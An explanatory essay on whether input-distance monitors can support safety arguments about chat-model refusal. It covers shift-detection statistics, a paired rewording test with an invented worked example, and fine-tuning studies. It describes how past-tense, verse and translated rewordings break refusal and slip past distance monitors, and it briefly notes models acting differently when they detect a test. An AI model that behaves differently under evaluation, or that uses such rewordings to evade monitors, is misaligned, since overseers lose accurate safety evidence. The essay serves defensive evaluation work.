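Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran this test on embeddings from four safety classifiers. The test detected all 120 simulated shifts in the first full window of 100 prompts, with false alarm rates of 0% to 10% per window. But every prompt in those windows had changed, and most were harmful prompts replacing harmless ones, a much larger change than rewording one request in 1,000. The test also returned only a yes or no, without indicating how serious the change was.

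Detection was harder when only some of the traffic changed. Leong simulated a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of classifier scores. With a window of 100 prompts, the test detected the shift in 80% of runs only when at least about 20% of the traffic had changed. Cumulative tests, which add up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, the lowest share tested, after about 930 prompts. They might detect smaller shares if run for longer, but 4% is 40 times the share of harmful requests in the dilution example.

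Sensitive tests also raise false alarms. When Leong replaced a uniform set of harmless prompts with a mixture that included creative writing, code and longer conversations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. In two runs of the same experiment, one of the cumulative tests had a false alarm rate that reached 100% in one run and stayed near 6% in the other.

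Some tests are designed for changes that affect very few observations. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* presents one that checks for a small excess of extreme values, and *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) adapts it to comparing two samples. Suppose 100,000 prompts are scored for unusualness and the scores follow a bell curve. About 135 prompts will score more than three standard deviations above average by chance, give or take 12. If rewording raises the scores of 100 harmful requests by three standard deviations, about 50 of them join this group, a clear excess, but the average score rises by only 0.003 standard deviations, about the size of its sampling error.

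If the rewording raises each score by only one standard deviation, though, about two harmful requests join the group, too few to notice. This smaller rise seems more likely for requests in the past tense, because they read like ordinary questions. If the scores of the harmless requests in a new language rise by three standard deviations, those requests add about 2,500 extreme scores and set off a far stronger alarm than the harmful requests do.

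### Monitoring only sensitive requests

A developer could reduce the dilution by monitoring only requests on sensitive topics. If a topic filter kept every harmful request and 1% of the harmless ones, it would keep about 1,100 of 100,000 requests, and 9% of those would be harmful. The rewording could then shift the average of this subset by 0.041, against a sampling error of about 0.043. In the full traffic, the shift was only a tenth of the sampling error. With a million requests before filtering, the shift in the subset would be about three times the sampling error.

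The filter would also remove most of the harmless drift. But if the 5% of users who change language ask about sensitive topics as often as everyone else, they can still move the subset's average by about 0.045, slightly more than the harmful rewording does.

A more serious problem is that the filter has to catch harmful requests after people reword them. At the block rates of OpenAI's o1 input filter (78% for present-tense requests and 27% for past-tense ones), the subset would contain 78 harmful requests before rewording and 27 after. The total number of flagged requests would fall from about 1,077 to 1,026, a drop that chance could easily explain. Anyone who did notice the drop would see what looked like people sending fewer harmful requests.

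### Measuring the answers

A score computed from the inputs alone is the same for every model, so even a perfect test of the inputs could not show whether refusal had changed. Refusal can also change while the inputs stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can occur in the model, the tools around it or the policy that governs its refusals. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found that inputs can drift without harming performance, and that stable inputs don't guarantee correct behaviour. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live use.

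Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful. They train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, then have people label the inputs it is most confident are new to see whether the deployed model gets them right. This is sensible for a broad change, but in the dilution example the labeled inputs would mostly be the harmless requests in a new language, and the reworded harmful ones would probably go unchecked.

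The alternative is to monitor the error rate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should go off only when a shift does harm, since many shifts barely affect performance. Measuring errors normally requires correct labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses estimated errors instead, and reports good control of false alarms even when the estimates are imperfect. But *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) objects that guarantees without labels rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

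Their own method combines many labels from a model with a few from people. For example, suppose an AI judge marks 0.30% of a large batch of answers as unsafe. In a separate sample of 2,000 answers, the judge marks 0.35% as unsafe and people mark 0.25%. The judge seems to overcount by 0.10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large batch is 0.20%. The human labels remove the judge's bias on average, even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes the estimate less precise.

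In the dilution example, even checking a random sample of answers would work better than any of the distances. In a sample of 10,000 answers, the expected number of unsafe ones is 0.1 before the rewording and 5.7 after it. If an AI judge found all the unsafe answers but also wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, people would have about 16 flagged answers to read after the rewording.

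## Testing a distance measure before a safety argument relies on it

Suppose a developer tests a chat model on a few hundred harmful requests before release and finds that it gives unsafe answers to 1% of them. Six months later, the developer argues that this rate still holds because live inputs remain within distance $d$ of the test inputs. This argument is convenient because the developer can compute the distance with a small encoder instead of testing the model again.

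A developer can use such a distance as a warning, running a new safety test when the distance is large. A large distance doesn't have to mean that anything is wrong, since a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary test. The developer can also use a small distance as support for skipping the test, but this is reasonable only if refusal is stable within $d$, meaning that the model almost never starts to comply when someone rewords a harmful request and the new version stays within $d$ of the tested inputs.

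A distance measure can be useful as a warning even if it is worthless as support for a safety argument. If it misses a dangerous change, the developer is no worse off than with no monitor, provided that nobody takes the lack of an alarm as evidence of safety, but the developer's claim relies on that inference.

### What safety-case guidance recommends

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases for vehicles already include a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes such a safety case for an automotive system called SMIRK. The monitor uses distance as a warning for each input. If an input falls outside the expected range, a safety response can stop the model's output from directly influencing what the system does.

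A safety argument still needs separate evidence for inputs inside the expected range. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, proposes that guarantees lapse whenever a system leaves its certified operating conditions. It also lists as an open problem that the check for whether the system is still inside those conditions may become unreliable as inputs drift. *CUBICS* (2026) adds that runtime monitors typically report only whether a system has violated a constraint, not how likely it is to fail. A distance threshold doesn't estimate the likelihood of failure either.

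For refusal, the most relevant example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a hypothetical developer's argument claim by claim. One claim is that the test requests represent what users pursuing a particular kind of harm would ask for, but the argument doesn't assume that users will word those requests as the test did. The developer pays a red team to get round the safeguards using any input they like, and measures how long they take to get the requests answered. Because this allows for unfamiliar wording, the argument doesn't need a limit on input distance.

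The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example also keeps testing after release, and commits to reducing the risk within one month of noticing that it is rising. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release. It also encourages them to state their assumptions. A developer who assumes that inputs within $d$ get the same refusal rate should at least write that down, because it is a large assumption.

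*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. It recommends asking for a justification of how long such a safety case stays valid, and for an account of what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For the distance claim, the obvious example of such behaviour is an unsafe reply to a reworded request that lies within $d$, which a monitor that only embeds inputs can't observe.

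There seems to be no standard way to choose $d$. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held with government and outside experts. Participants complained that monitoring lacks standards, and they wanted baselines with "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One also said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly.

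### A paired test, step by step

A developer can check both uses of a distance with a single experiment.

1. Choose harmful requests that the model refuses, and match each with a harmless request of similar length and sentence structure. A request about making something dangerous might go with "How do people make candles?"
2. Apply the same surface-level changes to both halves of each pair. Include changes that broke refusal in earlier experiments, such as the past tense and verse, and changes that ordinary users make, such as a different layout.
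3. Have people check that the harmful versions kept their purpose and that the harmless ones are still harmless.
4. Send each harmful original again, as many times as it has new versions. This shows how many refusals disappear by chance when nothing has changed.
5. Record the model's reply to every version, and the distance that the deployed monitor would compute. A live monitor doesn't know which tested request an input came from, so it usually measures the distance to the nearest text in the reference set, which may be an unrelated harmless one.
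6. Within each kind of change, measure how well distance predicts lost refusals, meaning unsafe replies to new versions of requests that the model originally refused.
7. Set the alarm threshold on the reworded harmless requests. Feng and colleagues set theirs on familiar safe conversations, and one of their detectors then flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.
8. Repeat the test after any update to the model or the encoder.

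In the fifth step, the developer also has to decide what the reference set contains. If it contains only the harmful requests from the safety test, most ordinary traffic will be far from it and the monitor will raise alarms constantly. If it also contains ordinary traffic, a reworded harmful request may count as familiar because it resembles a harmless question.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

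All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer prepares 200 pairs of requests and rewords 50 pairs in each of four ways. The model refused all 200 harmful originals, and sending them again produced no unsafe replies. People confirmed that every reworded request kept its original purpose. The reference set contains all 400 original requests, and the monitor flags any request whose distance from the nearest original is more than 0.30.

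| Change (50 pairs each) | Lost refusals | Lost refusals flagged | Harmless versions flagged | Harmful versions within 0.30 | Lost refusals within 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Past tense | 20 | 1 | 3 | 47 | 19 |
| Translation | 4 | 2 | 26 | 24 | 2 |
| Verse | 24 | 22 | 46 | 4 | 2 |
| All 200 pairs | 50 | 25 | 75 | 125 | 25 |

The monitor flags 25 of the 50 lost refusals, a detection rate of 50%. It also flags 75 of the 200 harmless versions, a false alarm rate of 37.5%. Based on these totals, the distance seems to provide a little information about safety.

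That advantage disappears within each kind of change. The detection rate is 5% for the past tense, 50% for translation and 92% for verse, and the false alarm rates are 6%, 52% and 92%. The totals look better only because verse is both far from the originals and good at breaking refusal, so a distance threshold catches most poems without separating those that get an unsafe answer from the rest.

The overall detection rate also depends on the developer's choice to test equal numbers of each change. Attackers can choose which change to use, and the monitor would catch 92% of their successful requests if they wrote only poems but 5% if they used only the past tense.

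Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that at 0.50 the monitor flags only 10 harmless poems and 5 of the harmful poems that got unsafe answers. The false alarm rate falls to a more acceptable 5%, but detection falls to 10%.

The last two columns test whether the distance can support the safety argument. Of the 125 harmful versions within the supposedly safe distance of 0.30, 25 (20%) got unsafe answers, compared with 0% of the originals, so the developer's claim is false. Among the past-tense versions alone, 19 of 47 (40%) got unsafe answers.

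The developer could try a smaller $d$. Suppose only the 50 layout changes stay within 0.05. Two of them still got unsafe answers, and a rate of 4% may be too high for a dangerous topic. A limit that strict would also exclude most harmless questions that differ from the reference set in tense or language, so the claim would cover very little real traffic.

Showing that refusal is stable takes many examples. Even if none of the 125 versions had led to an unsafe answer, the true rate of unsafe answers could still plausibly be as high as 2.4% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The developer would need about 300 versions without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The result would still apply only to the kinds of change in the test.

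Two hundred pairs are also too few to measure detection for changes that seldom break refusal. Translation broke only four refusals, so the 95% confidence interval for its 50% detection rate runs from about 7% to 93%. A real test would need several hundred translated requests, or a model that refuses less reliably, to estimate that rate with useful precision.

### Repeating the test after an update

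The last step in the test matters because a model can start refusing less often while the inputs stay the same. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless data, mostly with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. After LoRA training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, refusal was weaker in all 21 resulting models, and harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 percentage points.

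Data for narrower tasks mostly changed harmful compliance by only a few points, but a set of school maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points on one model. A developer therefore can't safely skip the test just because the new training data look innocent. Harmful compliance also varied with the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. For the same model and data, it varied between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

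An encoder would measure a distance of zero between the test requests before and after any of these updates, because the requests don't change. Replacing the encoder changes all the distances but not the model's refusals, so the developer can reuse the recorded replies when resetting the threshold.

### Does refusal weaken with distance from the training examples?

Mismatched generalization implies that it should, and Wang (2026) tests this directly in *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*. He starts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of more than 80,000 prompts. He selects 47 prompts that have many close neighbours, fine-tunes a model to refuse them, and tests the model on 2,999 other prompts at varied distances from the 47.

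Wang uses three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger model judges their answers. He computes distances from each model's own embeddings, reduced to fewer dimensions. Using the model's own embeddings is closer to what the theory requires than using a separate text encoder. He presented the design at a seminar in May 2026 but does not appear to have published the results.

The design is good, but its results would need careful interpretation. All three models had already been trained by their developers, so a test prompt far from the 47 may be close to a refusal example from that training that nobody outside the company has seen. Prompts at different distances may also ask for different things, so a fall in refusal could come from the topic rather than the wording. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in form. Testing those would show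 whether the fine-tuned model had learned to refuse harmful requests or just that style of prompt.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 2026) avoid much of the problem of unknown training data. They started with versions of three open models that other people had modified to remove the built-in refusal. They trained each model by direct preference optimization on about 7,400 prompts, each paired with a safe and an unsafe answer, and tested it on three public sets of harmful requests.

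To check that the test requests really differed from the training prompts, the researchers embedded both and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. When the classifier had to separate two random halves of the training prompts, its AUC was 0.503, about chance. When it had to separate the training prompts from each of the three test sets, its AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998.

The paper uses this analysis only to show that the test requests were unfamiliar, but its results also allow a rough check on whether more separable requests get more unsafe answers. These are the rates of unsafe answers after standard training, with one reply per request, GPT-4o mini as the judge and an average over three training runs:

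| Test set | AUC for telling it from the training prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 22.1% | 33.3% | 10.9% |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 28.9% | 35.2% | 17.8% |
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 15.6% | 45.9% | 2.1% |

AdvBench was the easiest set to tell apart from the training prompts. It drew the most unsafe answers from Qwen3-8B but the fewest from the other two models. So a developer who knew only the AUC could not have predicted whether AdvBench would be the safest or the most dangerous of the three sets.

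This is weak evidence against distance, though, because there are only three test sets, their AUCs are all close to 1, and their topics differ. A classifier can also perfectly separate two groups that lie very close together if each group is compact enough, so separability doesn't measure distance. AdvBench may stand out partly because of its format, since the paper's AdvBench examples are commands and its examples from the training data are questions. The order of the test sets also depends on the encoder, since HEx-PHI was very slightly easier to separate than SorryBench with a second encoder.

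Input distance can miss the effect of a change in training method. Kumar and colleagues sorted the training examples from easy to hard and trained the models in three stages. On Qwen3-8B, this cut unsafe answers to AdvBench from 45.9% to 9.7%. The test requests were the same and the training examples nearly the same, so no distance between the training and test prompts could have revealed the improvement.

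The paper gives some evidence that coverage matters. Kumar and colleagues sorted the prompts into twelve categories. After standard training, the models gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of test requests in the categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and to 16.5% in the others. But the rarer categories include political campaigning and unqualified professional advice, where models may be more likely to comply regardless of the number of training examples. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category, at 0.9% of training prompts, and the models gave no unsafe answers to test requests in that category.

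### A cheap warning or a direct test

The best argument for using distance is that it needs no judgement about whether an answer was harmful. Rao and colleagues note that correct labels for live answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, while an encoder can score inputs as they arrive. If a tenth of the traffic switches to a language that the safety test didn't cover, a distance measure can reveal this overlooked gap within hours. It would not detect a change in a few harmful requests among a million ordinary ones.

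The saving in computation is a weaker argument. Zhou and colleagues tested 370 harmful requests in five forms, which required 1,850 replies from each model. A service that handles a million requests a day produces that many replies in under three minutes. With an automatic judge, a large company could easily repeat such a test every week, though people would still have to check some of the judge's decisions.

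Developers who test refusal directly also don't have to assume that nearby inputs get the same treatment. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a safety case that keeps estimating risk during deployment, for instance through continuous evaluation or by paying people to report jailbreaks. Both methods can find a failure even when an encoder places the input close to ordinary ones. The institute also counts newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that matter for testing. A developer who reads about such a method can test it the same day, before it appears in the traffic.

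Direct tests have weaknesses too. A fixed set of requests goes out of date, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Rao and colleagues report that this has already happened in some cases. To address this, Clymer and colleagues explicitly claim in their safety case that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as in deployment. Measuring input distance would not help establish that claim, because a model could treat two similar inputs differently if only one seemed to come from a test.

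A developer can still use distance to choose what to test. When the monitor flags an unfamiliar language or layout, the developer puts the harmful test requests into that form, sends them to the model and reads the answers. The developer should also test some rewordings that the monitor does not flag. In the invented example, testing only the flagged versions would have found 22 of the 24 failures in verse but just 1 of the 20 in the past tense.
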